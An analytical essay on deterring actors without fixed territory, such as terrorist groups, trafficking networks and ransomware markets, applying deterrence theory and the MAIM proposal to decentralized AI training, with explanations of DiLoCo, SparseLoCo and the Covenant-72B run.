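# Deterring actors without fixed territory: terrorist groups, illicit networks and decentralized AI developers

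## What deterrence requires, and why diffuse actors are a hard case

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose by it. Courts, police forces and armies all rely on it. Most of its theory dates from the early Cold War, when Western strategists were asking what would keep the Soviet Union from starting a nuclear war. They assumed an opponent with cities, factories, an army and a government in known locations.

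Many dangerous actors are *diffuse actors*, groups or networks that act together but have no territory, capital or single facility that an opponent could threaten. A terrorist group may live scattered through the population of several countries. A smuggling ring may consist of a few businessmen with telephones and front companies, and some AI projects consist of volunteers who train a single model together over the internet. In his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002), George W. Bush told the cadets that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". Scholars of terrorism have argued about that claim ever since, and a similar doubt has arisen in the debate about AI.

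### Punishment, denial, incapacitation and persuasion

The political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, who disagreed with Bush in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), define a deterrence strategy by two elements: a threat or action that raises the costs an adversary expects from some behavior, and an explicit or implicit offer of a better state of affairs if the adversary refrains. They add that the deterrer must itself impose the costs, at least in some circumstances.

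Deterrence by punishment is the threat to harm something the adversary values if it acts. A government that spends heavily, after a large attack, on tracing and prosecuting the people who paid for it is using punishment to frighten the next donor. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it look unlikely to succeed or not worth its cost. Reinforced cockpit doors are an example: a hijacker who expects to end up on the wrong side of the door has less reason to board. (The door also protects the passengers if he tries anyway. Glenn Snyder, who drew the distinction between punishment and denial in 1961, classed that second benefit as defense, because it limits the damage once deterrence has failed.)

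Incapacitation removes the ability to act, whether or not it discourages anyone. Philippine forces, with American help, found and killed many members of the Abu Sayyaf Group, a militant organization based on the islands of Basilan and Jolo. Persuasion changes what people want. A state that pays for cultural exchanges to win over potential recruits imposes no costs on them, so by Trager and Zagorcheva's definition it is not deterring them.

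The difference between deterrence and incapacitation causes the most trouble in practice because one arrest can do both. It takes the prisoner out of action and may frighten his colleagues. If attacks then fall, analysts cannot tell from the decline alone which effect was at work, and the difference matters a good deal where replacements are easy to find.

### The basic inequality

The reasoning behind deterrence fits on one line. An actor refrains when

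*p* × *C* > *q* × *B*

where *p* is the probability that the deterrer catches and punishes the actor, *C* is the cost of the punishment, *q* is the probability that the act succeeds, and *B* is the benefit if it does. Punishment works on the left side, by raising *p* or *C*. Denial mainly lowers *q*, and persuasion lowers *B*. Incapacitation leaves all four quantities alone and removes the person doing the sum.

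Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100, on the same scale he uses to rate prison. On the eve of the attack, with an 80 percent chance of success, his expected gain is 80. A punishment he rates at −200 deters him only if he thinks the chance of suffering it is above 40 percent. Two years earlier, when the plot had perhaps a 10 percent chance of success, his expected gain was 10, and any chance of punishment above 5 percent would have been enough. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that states should set the trigger for punishment early in the preparation of an attack. Early steps are harder to detect, but a lower chance of detection and a milder penalty are enough to deter them. There is usually time for this. The September 11 attacks took about five years, from the first recruiting in Hamburg through visas, financing and flight lessons.

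In the formula, doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of being caught. People do not seem to behave that way. Tom Tyler of Yale reviews the research on criminal behavior in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) and concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in what people do. This makes diffuse actors harder to deter. They are hard to find, so *p* is low, and a harsher sentence is a poor substitute for a higher chance of catching them.

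### The conditions for punishment

According to Trager and Zagorcheva, either kind of deterrence requires that the adversary understand the threat and that calculations of cost and benefit sufficiently influence its decisions, though it need not be perfectly rational. Deterrence by punishment also requires that the deterrer be able to hold at risk something the adversary values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The threat must be credible, meaning that the deterrer can carry it out and would not be worse off in the long run for doing so. The deterrer's promise not to punish an adversary that refrains from acting must also be credible.

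Deterrence also depends on an easily overlooked promise that an actor who refrains will not be punished. Trager and Zagorcheva give a Cold War example in which a state adds nuclear weapons to strengthen its threat. The additional weapons may also make a first strike more attractive to that state, so its rival has less reason to believe that good behavior will keep it safe and more reason to strike first itself. If *r* is the chance that the same punishment falls on an actor who refrains, the left side of the inequality is really (*p* − *r*) × *C*, because only the added risk from acting counts. A militant who expects an air strike to kill him whether or not he joins the next plot has a nearly equal *p* and *r*, so the threat gives him almost no reason to refrain.

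Deterrence is a kind of bargain, so it requires some outcome that both sides prefer to an all-out fight. If the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, no such outcome exists and deterrence is impossible.

Skeptics doubt that terrorists can meet these conditions because they think terrorists are too irrational to weigh costs, too committed for any threat to outweigh the cause, or too hard to find. Trager and Zagorcheva consider commitment the most serious difficulty. They measure it by how much more a group values its political goals than ordinary goods such as life, liberty, property and social standing.

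### The return address problem

The return address problem is the difficulty of punishing an actor that the deterrer cannot find or that has no fixed location. The phrase comes from the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that terrorists lack a return address for retaliation.

Trager and Zagorcheva think the difficulty of locating terrorist groups is real but smaller than it looks. Some groups have a known location, as al-Qaida did in Afghanistan before the 2001 war. In other cases, states have the information they need but are unwilling to face the consequences of acting on it. After the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, the authorities captured the hijackers, but Italy released the leader of the group responsible because the United States would not accept the diplomatic consequences of preventing it.

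States can also hurt a group without finding its members. They can give military aid to the government it is fighting, support the group's rivals, or restrict travel and fund-raising, all of which make the group's political aims harder to achieve. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the people who are hardest to deter with prison are often the easiest to deter this way, because they care most about the cause. The ordinary risk of punishment is enough to deter less committed people, just as it deters many would-be burglars even though the police do not catch every burglar.

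This argument seems persuasive for militant groups with a local political program. It is much weaker for actors who have no cause that a state could set back, such as smugglers who want money. It also concerns one group at a time. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that a threat that would work against a single group may lose its credibility against many, because investigators, diplomats and special forces are limited in number. Small and numerous actors benefit from this even when each would be easy to find individually.

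### What diffuse actors own

How hard the problem is depends on what an actor has to lose, and here diffuse actors differ a lot from one another.

A terrorist group has a cause, weapons, money and sometimes camps, but no population to protect and often no base. Members of Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and Sendero Luminoso in Peru, for example, lived dispersed among ordinary people.

A trafficking network has workshops, front companies, bank accounts and contacts, usually spread across several jurisdictions. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan ran one that sold uranium-enrichment technology to other governments. Such a network has no political cause that a state could threaten to block, and no headquarters whose loss would end it. But its members tend to have legitimate businesses and comfortable lives, so they have more to lose than many militants do.

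A criminal market is even more loosely organized. In the ransomware trade, some people write software that locks a victim's files, others break into the victim's computers, and others launder the ransom. Each of them has assets, such as servers, cryptocurrency or a reputation under a false name, but the market itself has none, and it has no leader who could receive a threat or accept an offer for it. Trager and Zagorcheva observe that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if few others are willing to take their places, and in a profitable market many people are willing.

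An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train it by having it predict the next piece of a text, measuring the error, and adjusting all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The whole process, from the initial random numbers to the finished model, is called a training run.

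Compute is the amount of processing a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would complete a little under 10^22 in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need more than 11,000 such chips running continuously for 100 days, which is why large developers concentrate their chips in large data centers. Decentralized training instead spreads one run across hardware that has many independent owners and is connected over the internet.

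Many such projects aim to produce an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Once the model is published, neither its developers nor a government that arrests them can recall it.

The project itself may own little beyond a code repository, a website, perhaps a shared fund, and a server run by the coordinator (the person or team that assigns and checks the work). The contributors own their machines and have jobs, savings and legal identities. That gives a state plenty to threaten, provided it can find the contributors and is willing to threaten a large number of them for lending out a computer.

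### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage a project that comes close, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. Because each state expects this, none dares to race ahead.

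The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterward. By Snyder's definitions this is nearer to denial than to punishment, since sabotage stops a state from getting what it wants but does little further harm. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object on this basis that a state loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, would push it toward safer ones.

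*Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to be disempowered, 60 percent that it would then act, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down, which makes the chance of all three roughly 25 percent.

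All of this requires a target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state cannot easily hide them underground. MAIM has a target because this compute can be located. Delaney lists distributed training among the reasons sabotage might fail, though he adds that compute is currently very centralized. He has in mind a state that disperses its own program to survive attack, and a project that was never concentrated is harder to deter.

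*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, relies on nonproliferation rather than threats for actors outside the state system. When he released the paper, Hendrycks wrote that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, but that nonstate actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence". The paper models its approach on the control of fissile material and chemical precursors. States would track high-end chips and stop smugglers from diverting them, developers would guard the weights of their most capable models against theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious users. A more recent research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), likewise directs its proposed national deterrence strategy at hostile states, using sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

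Hendrycks's claim is weaker than Bush's, because the word "robust" leaves room for deterring some people from some things. It also concerns terrorists and rogue actors, and most people who would join a decentralized AI project are neither. They may value their liberty and property more than the project, so ordinary legal threats could deter them. Controlling high-end chips, the alternative to deterrence, is also uncertain, because it works only if a dangerous model requires such chips. A project that needed only hardware its contributors already own would escape both the controls and the threats.

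## How terrorists came to be seen as deterrable

Three months after Bush's West Point speech, his doubt about deterrence became official policy. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the fifth chapter of the National Security Strategy of September 2002, his administration wrote that traditional deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy whose soldiers seek martyrdom and "whose most potent protection is statelessness". If threats cannot hold an enemy back, a government gains nothing by waiting for the attack, so the administration reserved the right to strike first even when it did not know where or when the attack would come.

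The same chapter nonetheless contains a plan for deterring terrorists. The administration wanted to get better at limiting the damage from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whether terrorists or hostile states used them. It expected this to help deter people who had such weapons by convincing them that they could not get what they wanted. This is deterrence by denial, so the administration had given up only on deterrence by punishment.

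Scholars began to push back before the end of the year. In *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, the political scientist Patrick Morgan (2002) distinguished between types of terrorist and suggested that states could deter some of them. In the National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002), a panel of experts gave deterrence "a viable place" but expected direct threats to be only somewhat effective, since terrorists seldom communicate with the states they attack, neither side trusts the other, and states are unsure what terrorists value or whom to threaten.

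### Irrational, fanatical and hard to find

The usual objections to deterring terrorists are that they are too irrational, too committed or too hard to find. Trager and Zagorcheva answer the first by arguing that individual members may be unbalanced, but groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Robert Pape concluded that groups adopted suicide attacks because such attacks had worked against liberal democracies. Groups also set doctrine aside when it suits them, as al-Qaida did when it decided before the 2003 Iraq war to cooperate with Iraqi Baathists against the United States. *Deterrence and Al-Qa’ida* (Payne, Scheber and colleagues, 2012) draws on court transcripts, interrogations and captured documents, and describes al-Qaida's leaders as "conservative fanatics". The leaders planned at length, watched their targets, held trial runs, and turned down some proposed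 attacks as too complicated to succeed, which shows that they weighed risks and benefits.

States have sometimes managed to deter armed groups that had no home address to retaliate against. Payne and colleagues reviewed ten conflicts between states and armed groups, from the Barbary pirates in the early 1800s to Russia's war with Chechen nationalists, and found that states had deterred such groups from some actions at some times, often by threatening a host state, a patron or the leaders' relatives.

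The findings are less encouraging for diffuse actors in general. Deterrence looked most likely to work against groups that had central leadership, could be influenced by a third party, operated in territory the state could reach, and had goals that were neither immediate nor absolute. A group scattered across many countries with no leader fails at least two of these tests.

Two responses to the problem of terrorists' commitment shaped most later work. One was to look for less committed people around the group, and the other was to find something that even the most committed would hate to lose.

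### The parts of a terrorist system

The Pentagon's research agency asked Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND, an American research organization, what members of al-Qaida hold dear and how the United States could put it at risk. The agency hoped for a theory as useful as nuclear deterrence had been. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) decided that the Cold War was a poor model and called deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva quote this as a verdict against deterring terrorists, which is a little unfair. Davis and Jenkins thought the question "can al-Qaida be deterred?" was too coarse, and wanted officials to ask whom a given effort might influence, to do or not do what, and under which circumstances.

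To make that possible, they broke the organization into classes of people. The top leaders and their lieutenants are at the center, with foot soldiers and recruiters below them. The outer classes are financiers, logisticians and other suppliers, the rulers of friendly states, the parts of the population that provide recruits and shelter, and the preachers and ideologues who give moral support.

The members and supporters of a terrorist group have different things to lose. Davis and Jenkins saw little hope of deterring Osama bin Laden, who had already discounted retaliation, and thought the most promising course was to kill or imprison him. But some of the wealthy men who paid for his operations had comfortable lives, families and reputations. People who give the group inside information or help with logistics have jobs and can go to prison. Even a foot soldier who is willing to die usually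 wants his death to achieve something, and Davis and Jenkins concluded from past attacks that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. Leaders worry about losing control and about looking as if they are losing.

Davis and Jenkins also distinguished two kinds of motive. Some terrorists are driven by the action or the religious commitment itself and will find new objectives when the old ones run out, so a state has to eradicate or isolate them. Others have practical political aims and stop when they achieve them. Davis and Jenkins put al-Qaida's leaders in the first group but many of the people around them in the second.

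Fisher's *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* (2007) accepts the division of terrorist networks into different kinds of actors, but argues that only very harsh threats would deter them, such as overthrowing governments, nuclear retaliation or killing terrorists' relatives. It argues that the United States would not carry out these threats because they offend its values. This seems right for the most committed members and some state sponsors, but is less convincing for a financier, who may well fear an ordinary prosecution. Trager and Zagorcheva also doubt that the harshest threats would work, since attacks on families or whole communities tend to win the group new supporters.

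### The same threat at different stages

Trager and Zagorcheva advise states to punish early steps in a plot, because when a state punishes matters as well as whom it punishes. A fixed threat weakens quickly as a plot moves from stage to stage.

Suppose a plot takes five steps (recruiting, raising money, getting visas, training and the attack itself), and each has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. A plotter values a successful attack at 100 and prison at −150. Whatever step he is about to take, he thinks the police have a 20 percent chance of catching him, so the expected loss from going on is 30.

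| Steps still to complete | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected gain | Does an expected cost of 30 stop him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 13% | 13 | Yes |
| 3 | 22% | 22 | Yes |
| 2 | 36% | 36 | No |
| 1 | 60% | 60 | No |

At the first step, this threat deters anyone who values success at less than about 386, but by the last step it deters only those who value it at less than 50. This fits Trager and Zagorcheva's remark that people who would die for a guaranteed success may be unwilling to start something that will probably fail. A plotter who goes ahead at the start will also not be deterred later by the same threat, because his odds of success only improve.

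If the police have only a 5 percent chance of noticing the first step, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, just below the expected gain of 7.8, and the threat fails to deter that step too. Early punishment works better only if the chance of detection drops less steeply than the chance of success toward the start of the plot. For a plot that starts with a few friends talking in a flat, the drop in detection may be very steep. Someone who values success at 1,000 goes ahead at every step regardless.

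### What the most committed could lose

For people like that, Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening the cause itself. They classify terrorist groups in a two-by-two figure by motivation, meaning commitment to the cause, and by whether the deterring state, or someone it has leverage over, could accommodate some of the group's goals.

| | Some goals can be accommodated | Goals wholly opposed to the state's |
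|---|---|---|
| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty and property, especially at early stages | Threaten life, liberty and property, especially at early stages |
| **Stronger motivation** | Hold the group's political goals at risk | No lasting deterrence; "temporary deterrence" at best |

They expect deterrence by denial to help in all four cells, and they treat both axes as matters of degree.

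Trager and Zagorcheva's argument rests mostly on the lower left cell. Many groups that cooperate with international terrorists care more about a local conflict. In 2001 Colombian authorities arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army on suspicion of training Marxist guerrillas in urban bombing. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that Irish nationalists had become interested in Colombian Marxism. Presumably they were trading skills for something useful at home. A powerful state can put such a group's political goal at risk by promising to stay out of the local conflict as long as the group does not help more dangerous ones, and threatening to intervene against it otherwise.

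The state has to be able to take back what it offers. Releasing prisoners, for example, gives it little leverage, since a highly motivated group does not much fear their recapture. The state also loses its leverage once it carries out the threat to withdraw the offer. When Western governments branded the communist New People's Army in the Philippines a terrorist group and froze its assets, the group announced that it would join forces with another rebel army.

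A state and a group may also share an interest in limiting the violence. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to break Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. About 400,000 people fled, and Hezbollah kept firing rockets. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva, writing in the winter of 2005–06, thought the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah were at war within months.

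No bargain is possible with groups in the lower right cell of Trager and Zagorcheva's table. From the American point of view, they put only parts of the al-Qaida network there. A threat may still make such a group wait while it prepares a larger attack, which they call temporary deterrence. They suggest this may be why terrorist attacks in the 1990s became fewer but deadlier. The delay is useful only if the state uses it to attack the group, and the state may mistake a quiet period for a sign that the threat has worked.

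Under the same framework, a state with the resources to pursue only a few of many groups can announce that it will concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the others, and because the groups distrust one another, they cannot easily agree to ignore the threat. The strategy depends on the state knowing who is doing what, which Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge takes considerable judgment.

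### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Their test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group seeking more autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The group showed its commitment in 2000, when it kept fighting after President Joseph Estrada ordered an all-out offensive and his troops overran its main base, Camp Abubakar. It had also opened that camp to foreign fighters at bin Laden's request, and it had ties to Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia. Yet its aims were local. It condemned the September 11 attacks, and the United States had little stake in who governed the southern Philippines.

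After those attacks, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the MILF put on the American list of foreign terrorist organizations, which would make it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In November 2002 the group promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence and even operational support against the Abu Sayyaf Group and a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the MILF.

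Trager and Zagorcheva compare this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf. Between January and July 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of its leaders survived, its activity moved from the island of Basilan to Jolo, and one of its bombs later killed an American soldier.

The MILF is a better test than most because its past cooperation with al-Qaida shows that it sometimes wanted to do what the governments were trying to prevent, and because the threat came suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the MILF. Still, the evidence only partly supports the conclusion. Peace talks had begun before September 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about what the threats added to the talks. In October 2003, almost a year after the MILF's promise, the American ambassador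 was still warning that its region would lose $30 million in aid unless it cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. The comparison with Abu Sayyaf is also imperfect because that group was fighting mainly for ransom money, so it had less of a political cause that others could threaten.

### Deterrence through repeated defeat

Steve Sin's *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024) surveys how later researchers extended these ideas. Some worked on indirect deterrence, in which a state pressures a third party that the group depends on. Others worked on deterrence by delegitimization, which targets the beliefs that justify violence. Still others studied punishment and denial aimed at organizations and individuals, including the killing of leaders.

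Cumulative deterrence departs furthest from the Cold War model. As Doron Almog described it in the US Army War College journal Parameters (2004), deterrence builds up over a long conflict as a state wins one engagement after another, until its enemy learns that violence will not work. Israel's version aimed to convince the Arab world that it could not settle the conflict by force "at an acceptable cost" and so push Arab leaders toward politics, according to the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in Manmohan Bahadur (2022).

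In the inequality, repeated defeats lower the group's estimate of its chance of success. A group that judges by its record will put its chances at 75 percent after succeeding in six of eight attempts, and at 30 percent after failing in the next twelve. Each defeat lowers the estimate only a little, and any success raises it again.

Charles Kirchofer, in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial*, considers Israel relatively successful at this strategy and recommends it for managing conflicts until a political solution becomes possible. But Kirchofer also cites Audrey Kurth Cronin's argument that groups sustain themselves through what their sympathizers regard as successes, which can be far smaller than achieving an overall aim. By that standard, a rocket that hits nothing may count as a success.

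Elli Lieberman, in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023* (2025), argues against the whole approach. Israel fought Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021, and each campaign was supposed to restore deterrence, but Hamas attacked again on October 7. Lieberman calls the result an attrition trap, in which a weaker side that cannot win battles turns the conflict into a contest of endurance, and limited reprisals help it do so. In his view, Israel's missile defense system, Iron Dome, made things worse because it made tolerating the rockets easier than fighting a ground war, which left Hamas doubting that Israel would ever start one.

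Lieberman thinks a state has to show its resolve with a ground offensive. His best evidence is the Sinai campaign of 1956, after which Egypt did not seriously challenge Israel for eleven years. The larger victory of 1967, however, deterred Egypt only briefly, which he attributes to the danger of overextension. Hamas is also an awkward example for a theory of diffuse actors, because it governed Gaza and had territory to lose. A ground offensive cannot take territory from a group that holds none, but the state still faces the trap Lieberman describes.

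### Whether this is still deterrence

By this point "deterrence" has a broad meaning. Davis and Jenkins replaced it with a ladder of influence that runs from co-opting people, through persuasion and threats, to "deter next time by crushing now". *Little Bit Pregnant*, an Australian Army essay on Israel, quotes a much stricter definition from the Israeli scholar Zeev Maoz, who describes deterrence as a drawn sword that has failed once there is blood on it. The political scientist Janice Stein likewise classes the use of force as war, not deterrence.

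Lieberman replies that threats are not credible until someone has demonstrated them, so a war can make later deterrence work. Rid (2012) argues in *Deterrence Beyond the State* that Israel's experience makes more sense in terms of the debate about deterrence in the philosophy of law than in terms of Cold War strategy. That shift seems useful, because one burglary does not show that the law against burglary deters nobody. Nuclear deterrence must not fail even once, but a society can survive most of the harms that diffuse actors cause, even when they happen repeatedly.

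Sin accepts that the expansion has caused confusion, and he asks states to specify what they want to deter. They may want a group to give up a particular tactic or kind of target, or to abandon violence altogether. A drone strike could serve either purpose. Killing a bomb-maker may lead a group to use guns instead, while killing a leader who insists on violence may allow his colleagues to consider alternatives. Sin adds that eliminating terrorists is never in itself the goal of deterrence.

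The objection does succeed against both ends of Davis and Jenkins's ladder. Winning someone over changes what he wants, and crushing a group leaves nobody to deter except onlookers who might have tried the same thing. The middle of the ladder still describes a reasonably clear idea, that someone who could have acted held back because of the likely consequences or the odds of success.

### Attacks that did not happen

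It is difficult to show that deterrence worked. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that an enemy who doesn't attack may never have wanted to. Studying only crises, in which the enemy was ready to act when threatened, introduces a different bias, because such enemies are unusually determined. Existing terrorist groups are unusually determined too.

In the ten cases that Payne and colleagues reviewed, states had rarely set out to deter. They had tried to destroy a group, failed to do it quickly, and found that its leaders had changed their behavior. Payne and colleagues treat this as a sign of deterrence, but a group that had lost the ability to attack would leave much the same record, and arrest data have the same problem. They also count a long postponement of an attack as deterrence, although Trager and Zagorcheva warn that a postponed attack may be bigger.

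The best evidence of deterrence comes from what decision-makers said about their reasons. In the years after 1956, other Arab governments put heavy pressure on Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to confront Israel, and he said publicly that there was no shame in admitting that Egypt could not use force at the time. Lieberman takes this as proof that deterrence can leave evidence even when nothing happens. Al-Qaida's decisions to reject attacks that looked too risky are similar evidence, though they reflect fear of failure more than fear of punishment. Few smuggling rings or loose online groups leave records this good.

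### Destroying a group and deterring it

The remaining objection concerns the promise to spare an actor who refrains. Davis and Jenkins observed in 2002 that the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organizations and that the organizations knew it, so it was unclear what either side could offer the other. Fisher lists this among the standard reasons to doubt that terrorists can be deterred.

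Sin describes states that fight a group while trying to deter it from a particular step, such as acquiring a nuclear or biological weapon. Payne and colleagues recommend this approach against al-Qaida. Its leaders already expected the United States to hunt them, so a threat to their lives added little, and Washington had to dispel the impression that it was "already doing all it can do". Payne and colleagues suggest that long imprisonment, which would deny the leaders martyrdom, might worry them more than death. So might the threat that, after a mass-casualty attack, the United States would respond with enough force to end any hope of achieving al-Qaida's long-term goals. This approach requires the state to hold back some of its strength in the meantime, which a government will find hard to justify if it regards the group as an urgent danger.

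Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state should limit the number of groups it tries to destroy. They would destroy only al-Qaida and the few allies that could not be separated from it, and would leave other groups alone as long as they stayed away from al-Qaida. They also think threats of force are most useful when force can disrupt a group but not destroy it, because both sides then have a reason to avoid an all-out fight.

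A promise to spare those who stop supporting terrorism is easier to keep with individuals than with organizations. A government determined to destroy al-Qaida could credibly promise to leave alone a donor who stopped giving, because it was targeting him only for his donations. The same is true of most enablers, such as shipping agents and companies that rent out servers, which can quit without giving up anything they believe in.

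## How decentralized AI training works and what it depends on

Whether any of this applies to a decentralized AI project depends on who its members and enablers are and what each has to lose. That in turn depends on how people train a model together without sharing a data center.

### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralized training from distributed training, in which one organization spreads a run over several sites that it controls. Policy debates often confuse the two. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, which it trained across several data centers. The start-up Prime Intellect used decentralized training for its model INTELLECT-1, running it on machines that different contributors provided on different continents.

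Large companies and start-ups have different motives for decentralizing training. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and companies struggle to find that much electricity in one place. Start-ups like Prime Intellect cannot afford such a site, and they want open models that could compete with the big companies' products. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the six most prominent of these start-ups had raised about $145 million.

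Distribution alone does not make an actor diffuse. A company with five data centers is harder to sabotage than a company with one, but it still has executives, shareholders and a bank account.

Kryś and colleagues also require a decentralized project to have no central coordinating entity. No project had met that standard when they wrote. They describe two ways existing projects remain centralized. A single server may combine everyone's work, or an organization may assign the tasks and keep track of the machines. In a full peer-to-peer network, the participants' machines would share both jobs. For now, ownership of the hardware is the more useful test. By that test INTELLECT-1 is decentralized, although one company organized it and chose who could take part.

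### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually split the work of training among many groups of chips, called nodes. Each node holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the training text. One training step goes as follows:

1. Each node runs some text through its copy and measures the error in the predictions.
2. It computes a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter, giving the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the error.
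3. The nodes exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each node applies the averaged adjustment, so all the copies are identical again.

The exchange is the difficulty, because a gradient is as long as the model itself. The time it takes is roughly

*t* = 2 × *N* × *b* / *W*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bits used for each, *W* is the speed of the link in bits per second, and the 2 accounts for sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 of them, so training would last some 5,000 years. If the nodes are to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the model can have only about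 600 million parameters.

Data centers avoid slow communication between chips by connecting them with very fast cables. This is one reason large training runs have needed a building at a fixed location.

### Working alone and exchanging rarely

Google DeepMind researchers found a way to avoid most of this traffic. In *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each node starts a round with the same copy of the model and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the start of the round. The nodes exchange only these differences, average them, and use the average to update the shared copy for the next round.

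Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and four nodes finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90. The average change is −0.10, so the shared value becomes 0.90. In practice, a second formula adjusts the change using the direction of earlier rounds. The nodes have trained for 500 steps with only one exchange.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters. The model predicted text slightly better than a conventional one trained for the same time on the same amount of data, with 500 times less communication. However, the nodes' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the standard measure of prediction error by 2.9 percent. The largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters.

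A node in this scheme can be more than one computer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that each node is ideally a set of chips in one place with fast links between them. Only the connections between nodes can be slow. Training also becomes less efficient as nodes are added. Epoch AI infers from the study's measurements that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the same penalty applies to every further eightfold increase, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data center to reach the same quality.

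Later methods also shrink what the nodes send. Nodes send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and keep a record of the rest so that small changes can add up over several rounds until they are large enough to send. SparseLoCo, for example, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each change's size and 12 for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each. If the nodes also exchange only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400.

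Two other approaches let smaller machines take part. The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model among the nodes, so no machine has to hold all of it, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model by generating attempts at problems and learning from the best ones. This method suits slow links because most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which each node can do alone.

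### Covenant-72B

The clearest demonstration of decentralized training so far is a model that the company Covenant AI trained with researchers from Mila, a Canadian institute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from web pages. Its training was the largest decentralized run at the time. In each round, the nodes computed for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

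Earlier decentralized projects were smaller and approved their participants in advance. Covenant AI let anyone join, and at least 70 different accounts contributed at some point. That figure is a minimum because accounts on the network can change hands. Each round used the work of at most 20 participants, with an average of 16.9.

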